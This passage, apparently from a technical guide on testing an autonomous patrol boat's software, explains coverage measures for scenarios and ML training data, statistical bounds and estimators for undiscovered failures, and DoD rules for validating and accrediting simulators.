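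Drafters should check which distance a tool reports. Qin and colleagues' dispersion measure finds the test farthest from its nearest neighbouring test, so it does not directly account for untested points. If every run were bunched together in calm, clear weather, the score would look good because no run would be isolated. Dispersion predicted detected faults less well than combinatorial coverage did, with a mean R² of 0.19 for random test sets and 0.49 for sets the researchers had deliberately spread out. Those results do not show how well faults could be predicted from the distance between the most remote untested point and its nearest test.

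### Applying the measures to machine-learning data

The boat's identification software learned from photographs, so its inventory should also include combinations that were missing from its training data. Set-difference combinatorial coverage measures the share of t-way combinations in one dataset that do not appear in another. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) explains that when test data is compared against training data, a score of 0 means the training data contained every combination in the test data, and a score of 1 means it contained none of them.

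For example, light, visibility and type of craft might form 27 pairs of values. If the test photographs contain all 27, but the training photographs include no dinghies at night and no fog at night, the score is 2/27, or about 0.07. The inventory names the two missing pairs, which matter more than the low score. Swapping the datasets shows which combinations the model trained on but the testers never checked. Testers can also replace the test set with photographs from the harbour to find conditions that occur in service but were missing from training.

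DOT&E has helped pay for a tool that does these calculations, CODEX (Coverage of Data Explorer), which began as a proof of concept for Project Maven. A team under Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech describes it in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). CODEX shows which combinations are present or absent in a dataset, how often each one occurs and how well a model performs on samples that contain it. The team found that performance varied more on test samples whose combinations were missing from the training data than on those whose combinations were present. The published account gives no figures for the difference, so it supports listing the missing combinations as risks but not calculating how often the model would fail on them. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites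 a related finding that training on a dataset with greater coverage led to a better-performing model, but this does not show that a test set with high coverage would expose more errors.

Adapting the method from software also raises practical problems. A software tester can write down a missing combination and run it, but if a fixed collection of photographs has no picture of a dinghy in fog at night, somebody must take one or simulate it. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center also acknowledges that testers often lack a clear way to divide a continuous condition, such as brightness, into bins.

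Some methods use features that a neural network has learned instead of a hand-written list of factors. Input Distribution Coverage, which Dola and colleagues introduced and *TEASMA* (2023) describes, uses a second network to compress each image into a short set of features and counts combinations of those features. It counts only images that resemble the distribution the second network learned. If jet skis fell outside that distribution, adding 500 photographs of them would not raise the score, although those photographs might be the most valuable part of the test. Other methods measure distances in the classifier's latent space, the internal representation in its last hidden layers, which *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) treats as a summary of what the network has learned. These distances usefully reflect differences that affect the classifier. But if the classifier confuses dinghies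 with fishing boats, it may place both in the same part of its latent space, and a test set without dinghies would then seem to have no gap there.

### How inventories go wrong

An inventory loses most of its value if the testers redefine the scenario space after the test to match what they ran. Suppose every run with a lost radio link turns out to be unusable. The lost link appears in 27 of the 405 pairs, so pairwise coverage is at best 378 out of 405, or 93 percent. If somebody then deletes "lost" from the table of factors, coverage rises to 378 out of 378, or 100 percent, without any new testing, and the report no longer includes the condition in which the boat has no human supervision.

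Dropping whole factors has a larger effect. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires coverage of pairs or triples only among factors chosen as influential. This reduces the number of runs, and the method also links each scenario to the malfunctions it could reveal, which helps an auditor. But suppose the patrol boat's testers decided after the runs that only six of their ten factors were influential. Six factors have 729 full combinations, and the 2,000 runs, each equally likely to use any combination, would cover about 94 percent of them. The testers could then report 94 percent coverage of all combinations, although the same runs covered 3 percent when all ten factors were counted.

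Rules that exclude impossible combinations can also raise the coverage figure, because the formula divides by valid combinations only. One line in a settings file saying that fishing boats never travel fast would remove only one of the 405 pairs, but it would remove a ninth of the full combinations, or 6,561 scenarios. If the rule is wrong, the testers have excluded scenarios that could really occur.

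The simplest protection is to keep the signed scenario space unchanged and record each later change as a new entry with a reason and date. The report can then give coverage against both the original space and the revised one. If the two figures differ a lot, a reviewer knows which changes to ask about.

Dating the list does not help with factors that nobody thought to list. The patrol boat's table assumes that one craft approaches at a time. The list has no entry for two craft approaching together because nobody decided to exclude that case, although an intruder might well send a slow fishing boat ahead as a distraction. The omission does not change any coverage score. Experiments on how people overlook missing information suggest that readers of the report may not notice it.

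Qin and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation. In three quarters of their test scenarios, they varied only the first 40, 60 or 80 percent of a program's settings and left the rest at their default values. This made some faults impossible for any test to detect, and the researchers removed those faults before calculating how well coverage predicted detection. That was reasonable for comparing metrics, but their correlations therefore apply only to faults that could be detected by varying the chosen settings. Part of the purpose of a weapon's inventory is to warn readers about the faults that its tests could not have detected.

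Testers can look for missing factors in accident reports from similar vessels, or ask harbour pilots and boat crews to write their own lists before they see the official one. Repeated runs can also reveal missing factors. Among 2,000 random runs with equally likely values, about 33 would repeat an earlier combination. If the boat follows a dinghy in one run and loses it in another with the same ten settings, a factor missing from the list made the difference, perhaps the exact starting position or the timing of a wave, and the testers should add it.

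## Estimating the failures that remain unfound

The gap inventory shows a decision authority which conditions nobody tested, but not how often the boat would fail. Within the tested domain, testers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate even if they have seen no failures, provided they drew the runs at random. Without further evidence, the upper limit outside that domain is 100 percent, so even a small share of use there can raise the limit on the overall failure rate more than all the use within the tested domain.

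### No new failures in 2,000 encounters

Before the random encounters begin, the testers list every failure region that the adaptive search found, then freeze the list and the boat's software. They count a failure inside a listed region as known and any other failure as new. Suppose they draw 2,000 encounters from the mission profile and see no new failures.

Let p be the probability that a single encounter produces a new failure. If the encounters are independent, the probability that n of them produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5 percent:

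upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 2,000 encounters the bound is 0.15 percent, or about one encounter in 670. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this boat's rate is below 0.15 percent. A report can therefore state, "With 95 percent confidence, failures outside the listed regions occur in at most 0.15 percent of simulated encounters within the tested domain."

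The same arithmetic applies to encounters after the test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the probability of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.15 percent, the boat would have a 95 percent chance of at least one new failure in 2,000 further encounters, which is its first hundred nights of service if the harbour has 20 encounters a night. The true rate may be lower, because the clean test is consistent with any rate up to the limit.

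The rate of known failures has to be added to the limit for new ones. Suppose the boat always loses track of dinghies in fog and dense traffic. If dinghies, fog and dense traffic occur independently, they coincide in one encounter in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, at the mission profile's rates (1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10). The limit for known and new failures together is then about 0.2 percent.

A single new failure among the 2,000 encounters would raise the bound from 0.15 to about 0.24 percent. Fixing the fault would not restore the original figure, because the fix creates a new build that nobody has tested. Drawing more samples and reporting only one with no new failures would also mislead readers. If the true rate were 0.15 percent, one sample would have a 5 percent chance of showing no new failure, but five samples would have a 23 percent chance of including at least one such sample. The report should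 therefore give the number of samples drawn.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Suppose the testers simulated 100 nights of 20 encounters each and generated the weather once per night. If the weather determines whether the boat fails, the encounters within a night will nearly all have the same result. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative calculations for tests that may depend on each other. In its example for autonomous vehicles, runs of consecutive failures increased the amount of testing needed to restore confidence.

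Finally, if the scoring rule recognizes only half of the failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.3 percent.

### Regions that 2,000 encounters would probably miss

A random encounter misses a region of probability q with probability 1 − q, so n encounters all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table includes the mislabelled dinghy, whose five conditions occur together in one in 30,000 encounters.

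| Probability of entering the region | Chance that 2,000 encounters miss it | Encounters needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 (mislabelled dinghy) | 94% | about 90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | about 300,000 |

The 0.15 percent bound applies to all unlisted regions together, so it also limits each one. It supports the narrow completeness claim that, with 95 percent confidence, no unlisted region within the tested domain accounts for more than 0.15 percent of encounters. The bound does not limit how many regions remain. Fifteen regions with a probability of one in 10,000 each would fit within it, and finding and fixing one of them would lower the overall rate by only a fifteenth.

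In a heavy-tailed distribution, many different rare events together account for a large part of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that trigger unsafe behaviour are distributed this way, finding enough of them may be unaffordable, even when the evidence on every known hazard looks good. The warning applies to programmes that plan to test, fix and retest until the system is safe.

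### Estimating unseen regions from rare ones

When random encounters do produce failures, the testers can estimate what they missed from how often each kind of failure occurred. Ecologists have long used this method to estimate how many species a survey missed. They have probably missed few if they found every species dozens of times, but more if they found many only once. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the idea to fuzzing, which is running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to expose errors. It treated each input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The patrol boat's testers can treat each failure region as a species.

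Suppose the testers set aside the list from the adaptive search and classify the failures in a random campaign of 2,000 encounters. The failures fall into five regions. Two were hit once, one was hit twice, and two were hit many times. If f₁ is the number of regions hit exactly once and f₂ is the number hit exactly twice, then f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.

The Good–Turing estimator puts the probability that the next encounter falls in an unseen failure region at f₁/n. The reasoning is that if any one encounter were removed from the record, its failure region would disappear only if that encounter was the region's single hit. Here 2 of the 2,000 encounters were the only hits in their regions, so the estimate is 2/2,000, or 0.1 percent. Testers can write, "We estimate that about one encounter in 1,000 would fall in a failure region that did not appear in the random runs."

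The method assumes independent encounters, constant probabilities and a correct classification of every failure. It gives an estimate, not an upper bound, and with so few hits it is rough. A common large-sample approximation for its standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, which here is also 0.1 percent. The general guarantees are weaker still. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 2,000 runs, that is a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points in the worst case, many times the estimate.

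Chao1 estimates the minimum number of failure regions by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number observed, which gives 5 + 4/2 = 7. The estimate is only a lower bound because any number of regions could be too rare to have appeared in the sample. Böhme compares these to species that live only on Madagascar, which a survey of the world's rainforests would miss if nobody visited the island. Testers can report that the pattern of rare hits suggests at least seven failure regions, of which the random runs found five, but not that exactly two remain.

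A small change in classification can greatly change both estimates. If an analyst counts the two single hits as the same failure, the record has four regions, none of them hit once and two hit twice. The Good–Turing estimate then falls from 0.1 percent to zero, and Chao1 falls from seven to four. Ecologists also have trouble with classification. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts were right only 60 percent of the time when judging whether two pictures showed the same bumblebee species. Chao1 also depends on which version of the formula is used. A version that corrects for bias in small samples adds f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) instead and gives 5.5 regions for the original record. Testers should choose the version and the rules for separating regions before they look at the failures.

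If every region has at least two hits, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, but failures may still remain unfound. The testers also cannot use the zero-failure formula by declaring all five regions known. They found those regions in the same 2,000 encounters, so the number of "new" failures would be zero whatever the results. To use the formula, they need a list of known regions from earlier testing or a fresh sample of encounters.

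### When the random runs contain no failures

Discovery estimators can also be applied to ordinary behaviour. The testers might classify encounters by the sequence of the boat's actions, such as detecting, identifying, following and alerting. If 60 sequences each occurred once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of an unseen sequence would be 60/2,000, or 3 percent. If every undiscovered failure would appear as a new sequence, the probability of such a failure could be no higher than the probability of a new sequence. But the zero-failure bound of 0.15 percent is much tighter, so the estimate is mainly useful for showing how much unfamiliar behaviour remains. It also does not account for the mislabelled dinghy unless the classification includes whether the label was correct.

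*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation from conditions that never appeared in testing to those that appeared too rarely. The tester sets a threshold, such as five encounters, and estimates how much of expected use falls in conditions encountered fewer times than that. This estimate is a sensible addition to a gap inventory because testers know little more about a condition after one successful run than after none.

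If the boat loses a dinghy, mislabels a speedboat and sends a late alert in a single encounter, counting all three as separate discoveries inflates the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary program. Its first 99 runs leave four pieces of code seen only once. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch and raises that number to 1,021, so Good–Turing gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain something seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3 percent.

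Lee and Böhme tested the method on eight real programs and found that its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Its estimates were still far too high for actual bugs, because most new behaviour in a program is harmless. In four programs with known crashes, its average relative error ranged from 39 to 348. Such an estimate is safe but may be too high to help a decision-maker much.

### Why an adaptive search biases the estimates

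All these formulas assume that each region's probability of being hit stays the same from the first run to the last. An adaptive search is useful because it changes these probabilities as it runs. As the patrol-boat search traces the edges of the fog failure, its single hit there becomes several hundred. After 8,000 adaptive runs, the log might contain six regions, each hit at least 50 times. The search could still have missed the mislabelled dinghy, but Good–Turing would be 0/8,000 and Chao1 would be six, which suggests that nothing remains unfound. The estimates would be this low because the search returned to the regions it had hit only once.

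A search that keeps moving to new parts of the tested domain can have the opposite effect. It may hit many regions only once, which makes the estimates of unseen failures higher than they would be from a random sample.

Böhme acknowledged the problem in 2018 but expected it to fade, because a search makes fewer discoveries as it continues and so changes course less. He ran a popular adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and reported reasonably low bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns, because the chance of discovering a particular error rises as the search adapts. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

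Corrected estimators can still have large errors. Lee and Böhme compared three of them in adaptive campaigns on eight programs. The reset estimator was too low by at least two orders of magnitude in every program, and the other two were too high by between one and two orders of magnitude on average. Overestimating is safer, but none of the three is accurate enough for a fielding decision.

Even with a perfect correction, the Navy would not know how likely the next craft in the harbour is to cause a failure, because the search does not choose each kind of scenario as often as it occurs there. The corrected figure would estimate how likely the search's next input is to reveal something new. Software testers want to know this partly so that they can decide when to stop. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of ending a campaign when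 it covers fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes.

Testers can correct both faults by using the 2,000 random encounters from the mission profile, provided they fix the number of encounters in advance and apply the estimators only to those encounters. The 8,000 adaptive runs supply only the list of known regions. If the testers pool all 10,000 runs and apply 3/n, they get a bound of 0.03 percent, one-fifth of the 0.15 percent that the random encounters support.

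Testers can check an estimator on cases where they know the answer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes using synthetic programs with known coverage limits, and also suggests changing the unit of sampling to see whether the estimates stay consistent. For the patrol boat, the testers could plant ten artificial failure regions in a copy of the software and compare the estimate with the true number. They could also group the encounters into batches of 20 and repeat the calculation. Good results would not prove that the method works on real failures, which may be rarer or harder to recognize than planted ones, but a large error would be a good reason to leave the estimate out.

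### Adding use outside the tested domain

So far every figure has applied only to the tested domain. Let q now be the share of expected encounters outside it, and u the upper bound on new failures inside it. If nothing is known about the boat's performance outside, the worst case is that it fails every time:

overall bound = q + (1 − q) × u

Suppose that heavy seas, in-between visibility and GPS jamming together account for 15 percent of expected encounters, after allowing for overlap. With u at 0.15 percent, the overall bound is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0015, or about 15 percent, which is about a hundred times what it would be without the exclusions.

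| Expected use outside the tested domain | Overall bound after 2,000 clean encounters | Overall bound after 20,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 1.15% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.14% | 5.01% |
| 15% | 15.13% | 15.01% |

Once exclusions make up more than about 1% of use, more simulation inside the tested domain barely changes the result. Ten times as many runs lower the figure in the bottom row by about a tenth of a percentage point. To improve the overall figure, testers need to learn about the excluded conditions.

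A modest number of trials in the excluded conditions can lower the overall bound substantially. Suppose the Navy carries out 60 independent sea trials, drawn from those conditions in proportion to their expected use, and sees no failures. To keep 95 percent confidence in the combined result, the testers can calculate each bound at 97.5 percent. That gives about 6 percent outside the tested domain and 0.18 percent inside it. The overall bound becomes 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.85 × 0.0018, or about 1 percent, which is lower than any number of simulated encounters in calm water could have brought it.

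The worst case is deliberately harsh, and few engineers would expect the boat to fail every time the sea gets rough. If they have reason to use a failure rate below 100 percent, they can do so and state the reason. Otherwise, the report can say, "If the boat failed whenever it met an untested condition, new failures could occur in up to about 15 percent of expected encounters." This bound depends on the tests and on the forecast that about 15 percent of encounters will involve untested conditions, so the testers should calculate it separately for harsher periods, such as a night of continuous jamming, when it is 100 percent.

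The bound is also 100 percent after a software update, unless somebody can justify carrying over the old results.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

A new failure in 0.15 percent of encounters may be tolerable if the boat briefly loses a contact and its supervisor notices. If the failure would make the boat ram a ferry, the Navy may want a rate below one in a million. Under the formula, showing that takes about three million independent encounters without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion.

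Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that such figures make it infeasible to verify the most demanding requirements by statistical testing. They considered an aircraft system with a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

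Fixing faults as they are found does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment on six programs, in which the failure rate dropped as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend continued. Finding just the last bug before reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faster testing could make the time manageable for a system that rarely receives inputs. If a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 16 days. But Butler and Finelli thought this would be of little use for flight controls, which process at least ten inputs a second.

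Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability of surviving a further time t after a clean test of length t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after the patrol boat's 2,000 clean encounters, such an observer would expect roughly a 50 percent chance of another 2,000 without a new failure. This is less alarming than the 95 percent chance of failure at the upper bound, because it averages over all the failure rates the boat might have, but it is still a weak basis for years of service.

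Failure data from a command and control system show that testing brings diminishing returns. By its fortieth failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and a model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. By the 130th failure, testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated average less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults first, so each later fix removes less of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

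Mechanical engineers can often avoid waiting for rare failures by testing under greater stress. A crane that lifts twice its rated load should manage the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress, because its failures result from specific combinations of events. The dinghy, for example, is mislabelled at dusk in a slight sea, so a successful run in the harder conditions of night and moderate waves would give no assurance against this failure.

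Simulation weakens the argument about time. Testing encounters is more like testing the slow system with rare inputs than testing a flight control system. If each encounter takes a minute of computing, 1,000 computers could run three million in 50 hours, although three billion would take them nearly six years. But a claim based on the three million runs would be about a failure rate of one in a million simulated encounters, and the simulator may be wrong more often than that.

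### The Bayesian reply

In Bayesian methods, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what people had reason to believe before the tests, and updates it with the test results. The resulting 95 percent figure is the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which is what many readers wrongly take the classical figure to mean.

Hardly anyone can honestly specify a complete prior for a new patrol boat's failure probability. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) started instead from an expert's incomplete belief about a failure probability, an approach that became conservative Bayesian inference. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, the analyst takes a partial statement, such as 80 percent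 confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

The calculation is short for the patrol boat. Suppose the engineers have confidence θ that new failures occur at a rate no higher than ε, and want to support a looser bound b. The most pessimistic prior puts the favourable share of belief exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n encounters without a new failure, the probability that the rate is at or below b is at least:

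θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With 80 percent prior confidence in a failure rate of 0.01 percent, 2,000 clean encounters support a 95 percent bound of 0.09 percent instead of the classical 0.15 percent. With the same prior confidence, about 1,100 clean encounters would be enough to support the 0.15 percent bound. But if the prior confidence is only 50 percent, 2,000 clean encounters support a bound of 0.16 percent, slightly worse than the classical one. The report can give the reasons for the prior confidence, which readers need to judge the bound, and then say, "Given 80 percent prior confidence in a failure rate of 0.01 percent, for the reasons stated, the tests support 95 percent confidence in a failure rate below 0.09 percent."

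The saving can be large when prior confidence is strong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that such confidence could reduce the required failure-free driving to a feasible amount. But the result then depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the engineers are 80 percent sure that the boat has no unlisted failures. After 2,000 clean encounters, they can be only 83 percent sure that the rate of such failures is below 0.01 percent. A decision-maker who doubts the original 80 percent has little reason to accept the 83. The starting belief would also be hard to defend for software that relies on machine learning, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* argues nobody can expect to be free of faults.

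The engineers might cite their record on earlier boats. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successful boats would give 80 percent. However, showing that each of those boats had a failure rate below 0.01 percent would have taken about 30,000 encounters per boat without a failure, and the record is relevant only if the new boat closely resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining a good record with a clean test improves confidence, but they expect only a modest improvement.

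Earlier tests of the same system are usually a better source. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), based on research for DOT&E, compares ways of combining developmental and operational test results for the Army's Stryker vehicles. One way is to give earlier data less weight. If a previous build of the patrol boat's software completed 4,000 random encounters without a new failure, and the analysts count each as a quarter of an encounter, the earlier tests add the equivalent of 1,000 encounters. The bound for the new build then falls from 0.15 to 0.10 percent.

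The weight of a quarter is a judgement about how much the update changed. Freeman's team also used normalized power priors to estimate the weight from the data together with the failure rate. This requires fewer assumptions but much more computing, and it is unlikely to settle which weight to use for the patrol boat. Two clean records agree perfectly, so they give little evidence of whether the new build has a fault that neither test reached. The analysts should show the bound for several weights, including zero.

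*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for reusing evidence after a software change, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator fields a system in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to support a longer period at the next. The Navy could begin with one boat in a quiet channel and a crew ready to take over. It could then gather evidence without first running a million simulated encounters, but the early stages would expose people to the failures the test had missed. The Navy would also learn little about how the boats handle jamming or heavy seas until one encountered them.

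## When the simulator limits the claim

A simulated encounter is evidence about how the patrol boat's software would behave in the real harbour only if the simulator correctly reproduces whatever decides the outcome. Suppose the simulator leaves out the spray that reaches the cameras in a slight sea. The boat could identify every craft in every simulated combination that includes a slight sea, and nobody would have tested whether it can identify a craft through spray. The upper bound of 0.15 percent on new failures would still be correct, but only for simulated encounters.

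Adaptive search tends to expose simulator errors that make the boat look worse than it is and miss those that make it look better. If the simulated fog is too thick, the boat will fail in it, the search will return to it, and testers who investigate will probably notice the error, but if the fog is too thin, the boat will succeed and the search will move elsewhere. Sea trials that only check simulated failures would also miss errors of the second kind, so some trials should repeat scenarios in which the simulated boat did well.

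### Verification, validation and accreditation

DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, a guide to modelling and simulation (M&S) for people who write test plans, explains verification and validation with a program that should add two numbers. Testers verify the program by checking that it adds them, and validate it by checking that the sum is correct. For the patrol boat, testers would verify that the code solves the wave equation the developers specified, and validate the simulator by comparing the simulated waves, and the radar echoes from them, with measurements from the harbour. If the developers chose an equation for deep ocean and the harbour is shallow, the simulator could pass verification but fail validation.

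Accreditation is approval to use the simulator for one stated purpose, and DOT&E recommends that the accreditation also include any significant limitation. For the patrol boat's simulator, it might read, "The harbour simulator does not model GPS jamming, so every simulated encounter assumes normal satellite navigation."

### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

The Department of Defense (DoD) regulates the validation and accreditation of simulators for operational testing in *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024). The manual requires testers to estimate both statistical uncertainty and systematic uncertainty, which more simulation runs cannot reduce.

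Suppose the simulated boat detects a dinghy in a slight sea at an average of 900 metres, over so many runs that this average is practically exact. In 25 sea trials under the same conditions, the real boat averages 820 metres, with a standard deviation of 150 metres. The standard error of that average is 150/√25, or 30 metres, so its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 62 metres either way. The simulator therefore overstates the detection range by between 18 and 142 metres. Another million simulated runs would not narrow that interval, but 100 sea trials instead of 25 would roughly halve it.

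The testers can then repeat the 2,000 random encounters with the detection range cut by 142 metres. If 12 of them produced a new failure, the upper bound would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The new bound allows only for the measured error in detection range. *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* (Werner, 2023) describes a DOT&E missile study that uses the same idea. The live data had statistical uncertainty because there were few live tests, and the analysts treated it as systematic uncertainty in the simulation.

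The testers would learn much less if they recorded only success or failure at sea, because measuring the detection range can reveal a simulator error even when the boat succeeds. Suppose the boat succeeded in 60 random sea trials and the simulator had predicted all 60 successes. Those sea trials would support an upper bound of about 5 percent on the failure rate even without a simulator. The perfect agreement cannot lower that bound, because the simulator could still be wrong in up to 5 percent of encounters.

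Averages can hide errors too. In *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing*, a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, McGinnity (2016) gives an example of four pairs of live and simulated results that differ by 6, −3, −6 and 3. The average difference is zero, although the simulation was wrong every time. McGinnity prefers methods that show how accuracy varies between conditions, such as a regression that tests whether the difference changes with the sea state.

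Such tests treat the simulator as right unless the data show otherwise, so a team with little live data will often find nothing wrong. With five sea trials instead of 25, and the same average and spread, the interval would extend about 186 metres either way. The 80-metre difference would then count as "not statistically significant". A report that uses this phrase should also give the number of live trials and the largest error consistent with them, here 266 metres.

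### What the 2024 manual requires

The manual applies when simulation results replace live data that the operational test needs. The operational test agency sets the accreditation criteria, including how much uncertainty is acceptable, at the start of the process. This timing matters because a team that has already seen an 80-metre error can easily persuade itself that a 100-metre limit is acceptable.

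The validation plan, which comes next, must give the range of conditions in which the team will compare the simulator with reality. DoD also requires it to describe any missing parameters and any conditions the team will not vary that could significantly affect the results. For the patrol boat, these would include GPS jamming, and would include spray only if someone had noticed that it was missing.

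The team must then state in the plan how far live data will cover the "operational envelope" (the range of conditions the team will simulate) and what else it needs to validate the rest "when possible". The patrol boat's plan might read, "Sea trials will cover calm and slight seas in clear weather and haze. We will also simulate fog and moderate seas, for which we will have no live data." Readers would then know before the first run which results live data will not support.

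DoD does not let a team validate a simulator with the same data it used to build or tune the simulator. With 40 sea trials, the patrol boat's team could use 15 to adjust the wave model and the other 25 to validate it, but could not use all 40 for both.

Accreditation covers only the part of the envelope that the team has validated. For a programme on DOT&E's oversight list, accreditation must come before the runs that will count as test results, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

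The manual's main instruction on unvalidated conditions is that, where the team has no live data, the results "will be discussed in the context of limitations". This is so vague that a drafter could comply by writing "The simulator has known limitations in fog", which gives a decision-maker nothing to act on. It would be more useful to name the missing comparison and the likely direction of the error: "We have no live data for fog. The simulator gives all fog the same density, so the boat may lose contacts sooner in a dense bank than these results suggest." DoD adds that a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation for part of the envelope, but does not say how to decide when.

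Every report on the simulation must include its uncertainty, assumptions, capabilities and limitations, and the live data used to validate it. The validation and accreditation reports must also explain how much the uncertainty matters for the intended use. DoD sends those two reports to the programme manager, the programme's test working group and, for programmes on the oversight list, DOT&E. The milestone decision authority is not a named recipient, so the operational test report should also include the uncertainty figures and the conditions under which the simulation was not validated.

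DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) complements the manual and covers methods for experimental design, hypothesis testing and uncertainty quantification. Its advice is optional and it names no standard or preferred method, so two agencies could validate similar simulators in different ways and both claim to have followed it.

### How the earlier memoranda differed

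The manual replaced three DOT&E memoranda, from 2002, 2016 and 2017. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016) was blunter, calling extrapolation "extremely dangerous" where the physical effects, timelines or threats differ significantly from those in the validation. A team without enough data could set the model aside and consider whether to correct it; collect the missing data; or attach a clear explanation of which areas lacked validation and consider more live testing. The memorandum also criticized teams that had accredited a model because plots of live and simulated data looked "close enough".

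The phrase about limitations is older than the manual. In *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, which draws on the 2016 and 2017 memoranda, DOT&E wanted testers to discuss all simulation results in the context of limitations, especially results without live data. The manual requires this only where live data are missing, though every report must still list the simulator's limitations.

In other ways the manual is stricter than the 2016 memorandum. It bans validating a simulator with the data used to tune it, and it requires a figure for systematic uncertainty even where no live comparison is possible. The memorandum had neither rule. Under the memorandum, a team with no data for fog could write "not validated for fog" and recommend more sea trials. Under the manual, the team must also give a figure for the uncertainty, and a decision-maker may trust a poorly supported figure more than a statement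 that the uncertainty is unknown. A drafter can give the figure and still write "not validated for fog".

### Estimating systematic error without live data

Without data from the sea, testers cannot measure how much a simulator differs from it. They can only estimate how large the difference might be under stated assumptions, and some of the methods DoD suggests are better for this than others.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, testers run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. For heavy seas, they might vary the height and spacing of the waves and the strength of the radar echo, and find that the boat loses between 2 and 20 percent of dinghies. That range reflects uncertainty about inputs already in the model. It does not account for effects the model leaves out, such as spray, and its width depends on the ranges the testers chose. A sensitivity analysis, which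 shows how much each input affects the result, also misses effects that are not in the model, but the team can use it to decide which measurement to pay for first.

The team can also compare the simulator with a more detailed model or ask experts to review it. The comparison will not reveal a wrong assumption that both models share. According to the 2016 memorandum, expert review is useful but not enough by itself to validate a model.

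Simulations have stronger support when they rest on physical laws. Werner, then DOT&E's chief scientist, argued that well-established laws and a limited number of live tests can support credible predictions in untested conditions. NASA measures small model aircraft in a wind tunnel, then scales the results up to full size with a continually checked airflow model. The National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed nuclear weapons without explosive tests since the 1990s, using known physics, current experiments and data from earlier underground explosions. But in both cases, the models are backed by a large body of relevant measurements. Werner also conceded that combat data may still prove the models wrong.

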